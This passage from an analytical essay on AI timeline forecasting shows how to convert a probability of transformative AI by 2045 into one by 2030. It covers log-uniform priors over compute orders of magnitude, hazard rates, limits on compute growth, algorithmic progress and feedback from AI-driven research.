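The close match is weak evidence for the rule, because Nesov was already thinking in OOMs when he chose the numbers. It also holds only for the two OOMs together. He put only a third of the 30% in the first OOM (models trained on 2026 compute and finished by 2027), where a flat density would have put half. The rule turns his 80% into 16% by the end of 2027, well above the 10% he stated. An even spread over the years gives 12%, which is closer.

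The density varies after 2030 too. Nesov's median was about 2034, because he thought that engineers would by then have had more time to use the available compute, and that continued failure would make success at that level of compute less likely. If the probability reaches 50% by 2034, the first four years of the 2030s account for 20 of the 50 points. At a steady pace those years add 0.8 OOMs, so his density there is about 25% per OOM, compared with 10% and 20% in the two OOMs before and about 14% in the stretch after. The density therefore peaks in the early 2030s, and the rule reproduces his figure for 2030 mainly because the low density in the first OOM and the lower density in the later 2030s and 2040s roughly offset each other.

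The probability for the first OOM is low because it reflects knowledge that a prior over the whole range leaves out. In a 2026 comment on *Sparks of RSI?*, Nesov said that his timelines hadn't changed much. He also kept the probability for 2026 and 2027 low because there is some visibility into the very near future. People know a good deal about what the next generation of models will be like and very little about models with a thousand times the compute. The rule is therefore most likely to be wrong when it is used to convert to a horizon only one OOM away, which is also where a forecaster can most easily do without it.

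The fraction also changes as compute grows. If the first OOM passes without AGI, only one of the four remaining falls before 2030, so the fraction drops from 40% to 25%. On the flat version of the forecast, the chance by 2045 becomes 64/84, or 76%, and the chance by 2030 becomes 19%.

### Even spreads and constant hazards

The rule gives 40%, rather than the 25% from an even spread over time, only because growth in compute is projected to slow around 2030. If developers added the same number of OOMs every year until 2045, five of the twenty years would contain a quarter of the OOMs, and both methods would give 25%.

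Another common method assumes a constant yearly hazard, meaning that TAI has the same chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already. If the hazard is h, the chance that TAI has not arrived after n years is (1 − h)^n. A probability of 80% by 2045 leaves a 20% chance that TAI has not arrived after twenty years, which requires a hazard of 7.7%. The chance that it has not arrived after five years is then 67%, so the chance by 2030 is 33%, or 41% of the probability by 2045. If the probability by 2045 is only 20%, the hazard is 1.1% and the chance by 2030 is 5.4%, or 27% of the probability by 2045.

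In general, when the earlier date is a quarter of the way to the later one and P is the late probability, a constant yearly hazard gives a fraction of

[1 − (1 − P)^(1/4)] / P.

This fraction is close to 25% when P is small and rises with P, because if TAI is very likely to arrive by 2045, it will usually have arrived well before then, leaving little probability for the last few years. The log-uniform fraction stays at 40% whatever P is. The two methods agree when P is 80%, but only by coincidence. The log-uniform method puts more probability on the early years because compute grows fastest then, and the other method does so because TAI is likely to have arrived before the later years.

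A hazard can also be constant per OOM, which concentrates probability early for both reasons. The table compares the four assumptions, with two OOMs before 2030 and three after.

| Assumption | Chance by 2030 if 80% by 2045 | Fraction | Chance by 2030 if 20% by 2045 | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability per OOM | 32% | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| Equal probability per year | 20% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
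| Constant hazard per year | 33% | 41% | 5.4% | 27% |
| Constant hazard per OOM | 47% | 59% | 8.5% | 43% |

When the late probability is low, the choice between equal probability and constant hazard hardly matters, but the choice between years and OOMs matters a lot. When the late probability is 80%, both choices matter. Equal probability per OOM then gives each of the five OOMs 16 points. The hazard in the first OOM is 16%, but by the fifth only 36 points are left, so the hazard is 16/36, or 44%. Someone who holds this view must expect to become more confident about the next tenfold increase each time one fails to produce transformative AI. That makes sense if they are sure that the requirement is not far ahead. If failures would instead make them doubt the whole approach, they need a falling hazard, which puts more of the late probability before 2030.

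### What a smooth distribution implies

Many people would reject an exactly flat density but accept that the distribution should have no sudden jumps. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher on AI timelines, tried to get a similar conversion from this weaker assumption when he reviewed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith published their exchange in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Kokotajlo's premise was that anyone who gives an 80% chance that twelve more OOMs would be enough with the ideas of 2020 should give at least a 40% chance that six would be.

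Carlsmith objected that this seems to require a log-uniform distribution over the twelve OOMs, which is a much stronger claim than saying the distribution shouldn't spike near twelve. Kokotajlo answered by drawing the least spiky curve he could with 80% of its probability below twelve but concentrated near the top of that range. Only 20% is left for everything beyond twelve, so the curve must fall steeply after its peak. Someone with this distribution would have to be confident that they could distinguish between two outlandish and nearly identical scenarios, such as one with slightly less than twelve extra OOMs of compute and one with slightly more.

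Carlsmith then accepted something close to the premise for people who start from 80%. His own probabilities were 65% for twelve OOMs and 25% for six, so the second was 38% of the first. Kokotajlo agreed that these numbers are reasonable when the late probability is lower, because the curve can then peak near twelve OOMs and decline gently beyond it.

A bell curve with 5% of its probability below the starting point and 80% below twelve OOMs has 34% below six. If 65% lies below twelve instead, 26% lies below six, almost exactly Carlsmith's figure. So smoothness requires a substantial near-term probability, but doesn't guarantee that it will be half the probability by the later date.

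Kokotajlo had faced the same issue in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), which imagines what developers could build with 2020 ideas and a trillion times as much computation. Cotra's distribution put about half of its probability below 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo worked out what would follow for someone who put 80% there, scaling up everything below 10^35 in proportion. This raised the probability of transformative AI by a little after 2040 from Cotra's 30% to 48%, and moved the median about ten years earlier.

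This is the conversion rule in another form, since 30/50 and 48/80 are both 60%. But Kokotajlo thought the result was unrealistic because the probability drops abruptly at 10^35 FLOP. Someone who puts 80% of their probability below that amount should expect the density to start falling before it, which shifts probability towards less compute and earlier dates.

His criticism applies to a flat reading of Nesov's forecast. At 16 points per OOM, the 20% left after 2045 would run out after another 1.25 OOMs, so unless the forecaster is certain that AGI needs no more than that, the density must fall somewhere. If it tapers off before 2045, the fraction should be higher than 40%. A density that also starts low, as Nesov's does, lowers the fraction again. The flat rule is a defensible compromise between these effects, but a forecaster who has an opinion about the density at either end should use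 that opinion instead.

### An uncertain path

The fraction's accuracy depends on the projected path of compute, and small differences in growth rates compound over fifteen years. At Nesov's rate of 1.4-fold a year, compute grows by 2.2 OOMs between 2030 and 2045 instead of 3, which raises the fraction from 40% to 48%. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected about 1.56-fold a year, which gives 2.9 OOMs and a fraction of 41%.

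Whether slower growth in the 2030s makes AGI by 2030 more likely depends on which belief the forecaster holds fixed. If they keep the 80% by 2045, spreading it over fewer OOMs raises the chance by 2030 from 32% to 38%. But if they arrived at 80% by giving 16 points to each of five OOMs, the slower path reaches only 4.2 of them by 2045, so the chance by then falls to 67%. Multiplying this by 48%, the share of those 4.2 OOMs reached by 2030, gives 32%, as before. Forecasters should usually respond to news about the 2030s by changing the later probability and keeping the earlier one.

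Large disagreements about how fast compute will grow can outweigh everything else. In the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, one reader calculated that twelve OOMs would take about 75 years at the long-run pace of computing and about 12 years at the pace of the AI boom of the 2010s. Kokotajlo replied that he was assuming something closer to the long-run pace, plus some increase in spending, rather than extrapolating the boom. He added that the distribution over OOMs and the speed at which developers cross them are separate questions. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes fourteen common errors, one of which is assuming that inputs will keep scaling at the same rate.

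A forecaster who considers several compute paths plausible should average the distances and then divide, rather than average the fractions. Suppose a boom and a bust are equally likely. In the boom, compute grows by 3 OOMs before 2030 and 3 more by 2045, so the fraction is 50%. In the bust, it grows by 0.5 OOMs before 2030 and 2.5 more by 2045, so the fraction is 17%. Averaging the fractions gives 33%, but dividing the average distance by 2030 (1.75 OOMs) by the average distance by 2045 (4.5 OOMs) gives 39%.

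The second answer is correct if the requirement is independent of the path. The boom covers twice as many OOMs by 2045 as the bust, so if TAI arrives by then, the odds are two to one that there was a boom. Weighting the boom's fraction by two-thirds and the bust's by one-third also gives 39%.

In reality the two aren't fully independent, because AI that comes close to the requirement earns money and attracts investment. Nesov calculated that a training system on trend would cost about $770 billion in 2030, and thought this unlikely unless AI had passed important capability thresholds by then. The formula should use the path that developers would follow as long as TAI hasn't arrived. Forecasts that include growth caused by TAI itself make the later stretch too long and the conversion fraction too small.

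### Lags between compute, AGI and its effects

The derivation assumes that TAI arrives as soon as the path reaches the requirement. This assumption leaves developers no time to learn how to run much larger training jobs or to find the algorithmic improvements that more compute makes possible. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Carlsmith also allowed for a delay when he turned his 25% for six OOMs into a 20% chance by 2030.

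With a lag of L years, AI at any date reflects the compute of L years earlier. The absence of TAI by 2025 therefore rules out only the requirements that compute had met by 2025 − L. Suppose compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year until 2030 and 0.2 OOMs a year afterwards. With a two-year lag, the distances from the 2023 level to the 2028 and 2043 levels are 2.0 and 5.4 OOMs, so the fraction is 37%, slightly below the 40% without a lag.

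The effect is larger if the forecaster can see that nothing already in development will amount to TAI. They should then start from the 2025 level but still use the levels of 2028 and 2043 for the two horizons. The distances become 1.2 and 4.6 OOMs, so the fraction falls to 26%. Nesov's later views allow for both the lag and what forecasters can see in development. In the discussion under *Sparks of RSI?*, he expected compute to grow quickly until 2029 but the yearly probability of AGI to be highest, at about 10%, between 2027 and 2032. He thought some discoveries follow soon after the compute that makes them possible, while others need new ideas from people and take several years.

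The lag between AGI and a transformed world may be much longer. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) describes a path on which AI systems learn to build their own successors between 2028 and 2032 but learn new skills slowly, since each round of training takes weeks or months. Two or three years later, they make robots widely useful. Factories then need three to five years to convert to making robots, and robot-built industry needs about ten more to grow a thousandfold. There is enough compute to speed up research dramatically only after that, between 2044 and 2050. The work treats these dates as an upper bound, barring disruptions such as a ban, and still gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, because a breakthrough could come at any time.

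Such a forecast has no single lag. Suppose that transformation has a one-half probability of following AGI at once and otherwise takes twelve years, and that AGI arrives as soon as there is enough compute for it, on the same path as before. With no lag, two OOMs count towards 2030 and five towards 2045. With a twelve-year lag, transformation by 2030 would have required AGI by 2018, which didn't happen, and transformation by 2045 requires AGI by 2033, at 2.6 OOMs. The fraction is (0.5 × 2)/(0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.6), or 26%. The definition of the event therefore affects the fraction as well as the late probability. A forecast that uses an economic definition, such as Epoch AI's 130% threshold, should be converted with a lower fraction than one that uses a definition based on what AI can do.

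### Progress that depends on time

Progress toward TAI may depend on more than compute. Open Philanthropy's prior for AGI puts a separate distribution on each of its research inputs, including years of effort. Someone who thinks that AGI mainly requires a new idea, and that ideas come at a steady rate, should convert the probability using the fraction for time, 25% in this example, however quickly developers buy chips.

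A forecaster who is unsure which view is right can mix the two fractions. If q is the share of the late probability that comes from the time-based view, the combined fraction is

0.25q + 0.40(1 − q).

With equal shares, the fraction is 32.5%. Each share is the part of the 2045 probability that comes from that view, which can differ from the forecaster's degree of belief in the view. Suppose they think each view is equally likely to be right, and that AGI has an 80% chance by 2045 if the compute view is right and 20% if the time view is. The probability by 2045 is 50%, with 40 points from the compute view and 10 from the time view, so q is 20% and the fraction is 37%. The probability of AGI by 2030 is then 18.5%. Equal shares would have given 16%.

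The formula applies if only one of the views is right. Compute and time could instead be two independent routes to AGI. Suppose the compute route has a 50% chance of succeeding by 2045 and a 20% chance by 2030, while the time route has 20% and 5%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 60% by 2045 and 24% by 2030, so the earlier probability is 40% of the later one. This is as high as for compute alone, because the two routes are more likely to have both succeeded by 2045 than by 2030, and a second success doesn't raise the chance of AGI.

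Nesov's two and three OOMs count physical computation and leave out algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms also improve by one OOM every two and a half years, the rate in the ImageNet estimate that Epoch AI cites, even if compute growth slows. Effective compute then grows by four OOMs by 2030 and thirteen by 2045. These steady algorithmic gains lower the fraction from 40% to 31%, more than halfway to 25%.

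If finding better algorithms requires more compute for experiments, algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does, and 40% is closer to the truth. A commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* argued that more than 90% of algorithmic progress comes from scaling compute. Another agreed that compute matters but thought the evidence for such a strong dependence was weaker than it appears. When converting a probability by 2045 into one by 2030, this disagreement matters about as much as the one over how fast hardware will grow in the 2030s.

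### Late probabilities that already include social delays

A common mistake is to apply the fraction to a forecast that already allows for regulation, slow adoption or a pause in development. The fraction applies only to what compute makes possible, and these delays aren't proportional to OOMs of compute. Ord's list of errors also includes forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will".

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance by 2045, spread evenly over five OOMs of training compute, and society always takes ten years to adopt it. A transformed economy by 2045 then requires AGI by 2035. Training compute will have covered three of the five OOMs by then, so the chance is 48%. A forecaster who multiplies this by 40%, the share of the OOMs covered by 2030, gets 19% for 2030. That is far too high for a transformed economy by 2030, which would have required AGI by 2020, and far too low for AGI by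 2030, which has a 32% chance.

The remedy is to convert the probability of the capability first, then add the delay for the earlier date. This is easier when forecasters report the two separately. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of such jobs within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance within ten. If the two are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by adoption within three years is only about 6%, though Alexander's chance of AGI itself by 2030 must be at least 25%.

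Pauses also need separate treatment. Nesov attributed part of his 20% for dates after 2045 to a coordinated pause, and later wrote that a lasting one becomes more likely if AGI has not arrived by 2035 to 2045. Suppose a pause accounts for half of that 20%, so that the chance of AGI by 2045 would be 90% without one. If no pause begins before 2030, the fraction (40% here) should be applied to the 90%, which gives 36%. Applying it to the published 80% gives 32%, which is too low because it reduces the chance of AGI in the 2020s to account for pauses that would start later.

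## How fast compute grows and what that does to yearly probabilities

Under the log-uniform prior, the probability of TAI in a given year depends on how many OOMs of effective compute developers add that year. Spending on training runs, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency are all growing fast, but spending, which contributes most of the growth in physical compute, cannot keep growing this fast for long.

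### Three growth rates

Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 OOMs. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOMs. These add up to 0.71 OOMs, so about three-quarters of the growth in compute comes from higher spending.

Training compute for OpenAI's main models has grown more slowly than this trend, at roughly half an OOM a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd notes that growth has slowed in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He thinks this is because developers have found better uses for their compute, chiefly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

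Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The highest of these estimates, about sixtyfold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

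| Trend | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on frontier training | 3.5× | 0.54 | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute (product of the two above) | 5× | 0.7 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms, pretraining only | 2.7× | 0.43 | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Algorithms, from benchmark scores | 6× | 0.78 | Ho and colleagues |
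| Algorithms and data, all training | 10× | 1.0 | Epoch AI |
| Catching up with an existing capability | 60× | 1.76 | MIRI |

The last row is the least relevant to a forecast of TAI. It tracks how little compute developers need to match a level of ability that somebody has already reached. They can save compute partly by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers can't build the first transformative model this way, because there will be no earlier one to copy from.

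*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold, or one order of magnitude (OOM), a year. This comes from multiplying yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, then rounding down. Using Epoch AI's tenfold figure for algorithms instead, with fivefold growth in physical compute, gives 1.7 OOMs a year. With a 5% probability of TAI per OOM, the chance that TAI arrives in the coming year is 5% on the first estimate and 8.5% on the second.

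### Why spending growth must slow

AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is about 1% of world output. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power each year, so spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. If all AI capital spending grew at that rate, it would reach $10 trillion in 2031 and exceed today's world output by about 2036.

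The largest builders are also nearing the limit of what they can fund from operating cash flow. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. To spend beyond that limit, the companies must borrow, sell shares or use up reserves.

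Training compute has so far grown by 0.7 OOMs a year, while the supply of new chips has grown by 0.4. Leading developers have made up the difference partly by buying a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their combined share can grow at most three- to fivefold, or 0.5 to 0.7 OOMs. If they covered the gap of 0.3 OOMs a year only by increasing their share, they would reach that limit in about two years. Developers have also trained for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

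Spending more can't quickly remove the physical limits. Todd points out that AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. He thinks ASML might only be able to support 20% more chips a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, total computing power grows by about 50% a year, or 0.18 orders of magnitude. Electricity is also a limit. On current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take 40%.

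Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of delay. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the accumulated delays would push this to about 2035. The size of the delay is uncertain because some builders are much faster, such as xAI, which finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

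Training text may also run short. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP could make good use of 400 trillion tokens (word fragments), while the unfiltered Common Crawl archive of the web held about 240 trillion before 2023. Repeating the data helps up to a point. Todd considers the problem largely solved, because models can generate their own training examples wherever a computer can check the answers. Computers can do this more easily in mathematics and programming than in business strategy.

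Some growth rates have already fallen. New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between generations of chips. The capacity of the largest single data centre has kept growing faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count, and is now equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Another fourteen months at that pace would bring it to six million in January 2028, when Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million. Unless a larger site opens by then, the capacity of the largest data centre will fall behind its trend too.

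If the fivefold trend continued, training runs in 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much compute as those described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Few forecasters extend the trend much further. OpenAI's spending plans, reported in 2025, imply a slowdown from about 2028, and the AI Futures Project also expects a gradual one. For the years after that, Todd's figure of 50% growth a year is close to the 40% Nesov expects.

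### Whether algorithms slow down too

Effective compute depends on algorithms as well as physical compute. If algorithms kept improving by 0.43 OOMs a year while physical compute grew by 0.18, effective compute would still grow by about 0.6 OOMs a year. Growth would slow much more sharply if algorithmic progress itself depended on growing compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence that it does. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, this one change of design accounts for 72% of the measured efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. Much of the seemingly steady progress may therefore have come from scaling up one old discovery. But the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP, and the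 conclusion concerns runs up to 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scaling.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how a slowdown in compute growth would affect what AI can do. They measured this by the length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. METR, the evaluation group that devised the measure, calls it a time horizon. We call it "task length" to avoid confusion with the horizon of a forecast.

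Their model has two equations. Task length Y depends on effective training compute, which is physical training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

Y = F(AC).

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how strongly progress responds to more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows at a constant rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. So if training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, both parts of effective compute eventually grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of the total. Task length and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that requires F to be a power law, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length.

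To test the power law, Whitfill and his co-authors used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained several sizes with the same methods. They plotted task length against training compute on logarithmic axes and fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. The fit explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each run used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies task length by about 2.8, though the curve levelled off slightly at the top.

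Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's projected spending. In this projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the period of slow growth. When they allowed the curve to keep flattening, week-long tasks at 50% reliability were delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changed little. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

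The assumption that compute alone drives algorithmic progress is the weak point, and the record since 2024 counts against it. 80,000 Hours reports that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. The growth of compute has not sped up. Doubling every four months is an eightfold increase a year. If task length grows 2.8-fold per OOM of effective compute, that takes two OOMs a year, of which physical compute supplies at most 0.7. The rest must come from algorithms and data, or reinforcement learning must have changed how much task length grows per OOM. Assuming that algorithmic progress slows in strict proportion to compute growth therefore probably exaggerates the effect of a slowdown, though some slowing is likely because experiments need compute.

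### Two paths under a flat prior

Both paths assume that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. After that, growth continues at the same rate on the steady path and falls to 0.3 OOMs a year on the slowing path. If growth in physical compute fell to a quarter of its present rate and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, effective compute would grow by 0.25 OOMs a year. Todd estimates that two years of progress would take five to seven years if growth in both compute and the research workforce slowed dramatically, which implies 0.3 to 0.4 OOMs a year.

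The table gives each OOM beyond the level of 2026 a 5% probability.

| Year | Steady: in the year | Steady: hazard | Steady: by year's end | Slowing: in the year | Slowing: hazard | Slowing: by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5.0% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 2030 | 5% | 5.9% | 20% | 5% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 2031 | 5% | 6.3% | 25% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 21.5% |
| 2035 | 5% | 8.3% | 45% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 27.5% |
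| 2040 | 5% | 14.3% | 70% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 35% |

The steady path is useful only for comparison. If spending kept adding 0.54 OOMs a year to compute growth, a training run in 2040 would cost about 40 million times as much as one in 2026. If a run costs $100 million today, its 2040 counterpart would cost about forty times the world's annual output.

Although the two paths are identical up to 2030, the chance by 2030 is 29% of the chance by 2040 on the steady path and 57% on the slowing one. The same 2040 forecast therefore implies very different 2030 forecasts. If only physical compute slowed and algorithms kept improving at their present pace, effective compute would grow by 0.6 OOMs a year after 2030, each of those years would get a 3% probability, and the chance by 2030 would be 40% of the chance by 2040.

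### By 2030, or much less likely each year

In an article first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, Todd argues that AI is most likely to reach an important threshold while the compute and labour going into it are growing fastest. Neither can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, because chips, power and the supply of researchers are all limited. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. So by roughly 2028 to 2032, either AI earns enough and contributes enough to research to sustain its own progress, or progress slows and the chance of AGI in any given year drops substantially.

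The flat prior supports the last step. On the slowing path, the hazard falls by two-thirds between 2030 and 2031. Any smooth distribution would give a similar drop, because developers cover 70% fewer OOMs a year once growth slows. But the prior gives transformative AI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a further 15% chance of arriving between then and 2040, for a total of 35%.

Todd's own probabilities drop much less after 2029 than the argument suggests. He gives very rough probabilities of 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a medium scenario that ends before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the first scenario runs through 2029, the hazard is about 16% a year from 2027 to 2029. From 2030 to 2035 it is about 11% a year, since half of the remaining 60% falls in those six years. The steep fall comes only after 2035. This pattern is reasonable for someone who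 thinks AI will be close to the threshold by 2029, but it weakens the idea that 2030 is decisive.

The bottlenecks may also ease. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, while revenue from frontier AI is already around $100 billion a year and growing more than fivefold, so TSMC's AI customers could pay for more factories. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the usual price for it. A slowdown in compute growth after 2028 is likely, but its timing and size are much less certain than the two-path table suggests.

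The flat prior may also overstate how much a fall in compute growth reduces the yearly probability, because developers look for other sources of progress when one slows. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had mastered it by September 2026, even though pretraining had slowed.

### Cotra's hump

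Cotra's 2022 revision of her forecast led to an early dispute about such a rise and fall. She raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She also gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that the first transformative model needn't do every kind of science, because AI that automated most of AI research would soon lead to the other capabilities. This also made it more plausible to her that developers could build such a model by scaling up language models, without very expensive training on long tasks. She had also underestimated, by almost a factor of ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, though according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* the larger error in her inputs was on algorithmic progress.

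Commenters noticed that the yearly probabilities in Cotra's forecast rose and then fell steeply. The probability was 3.75% a year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% a year between 2040 and 2050. One commenter objected that if TAI had not arrived by 2040, her forecast implied only a 20% chance of it arriving in the following decade, which seemed far too low. Her forecast implies a hazard rate (the chance that TAI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already) of about 2% until 2030, 4% until 2036, 6% until 2040 and 2% after that.

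Cotra defended the hump in yearly probabilities. Spending was rising quickly because it had started low, so each year of the boom covered a wide range of the compute levels that TAI might require. If TAI hadn't arrived by the 2040s, developers would already be spending tens of billions on training and couldn't keep multiplying the amount. The objector agreed but pointed out that the slowdown could come at many different times, and that this uncertainty should spread the fall in yearly probability over many years.

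Both were right. Probability theory allows a hazard to fall, and a flat prior produces a hump whenever compute growth slows. The size of Cotra's drop, from 3.75% to 1%, is also plausible. Under a flat prior, it means that effective compute grows about a quarter as fast, close to the slowdown in the two-path example. The suddenness of the drop in 2040 is harder to justify. If the slowdown in the two-path example is equally likely to begin after 2028, 2030, 2032 or 2034, the yearly probability falls gradually, from 5% to 4.1%, 3.3%, 2.4% and 1.5%.

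A second oddity can't be defended in the same way. Cotra also gave about 10% by 2026, which left only 5% for the four years to 2030 and then 20% for the next six. To produce these figures under a flat prior, compute growth would have to slow sharply in 2026 and then nearly triple after 2030. One commenter suggested that growth might run out of room before 2026, but that explains the slowdown and not the later acceleration. Cotra conceded that the 2026 figure looked a bit too high and was tempted to move the 10% to 2027 or 2028.

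### When AI speeds up its own development

The projections so far assume that compute growth doesn't depend on how good AI becomes. That assumption fails if AI does AI research. In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, rising effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks in hardware and software research. This speeds up research, which raises effective compute further. Epoch AI's GATE model adds the wider economy, in which automation raises output and output pays for more chips. GATE implies that investing $25 trillion in AI today would be optimal. Epoch AI calls this result dubious because real investors are unsure of the returns and prefer to scale up in stages.

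A feedback loop doesn't have to produce an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition in elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Better algorithms change the speed of further improvement directly, usually for the worse because good ideas run out. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs only if

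(direct effect) + (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on research) > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the increase since coding agents arrived at roughly 9% per point, and it appears to be rising.

Even a loop below this threshold speeds up progress. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed around 80% of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

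Shortages of compute could keep the loop weak. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil likewise expects limits on experimental compute and real-world data to prevent a sudden acceleration driven by software alone.

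The conversion rule requires a single path for both dates, but feedback makes the path depend on when AI becomes good at research. On the slowing path, developers cover four OOMs by 2030 and three more by 2040, so the fraction is 4/7, or 57%. If automated research adds six more OOMs in 2029 and 2030, the fraction rises to 10/13, or 77%. If it adds them in 2033 and 2034 instead, the fraction falls to 4/13, or 31%.

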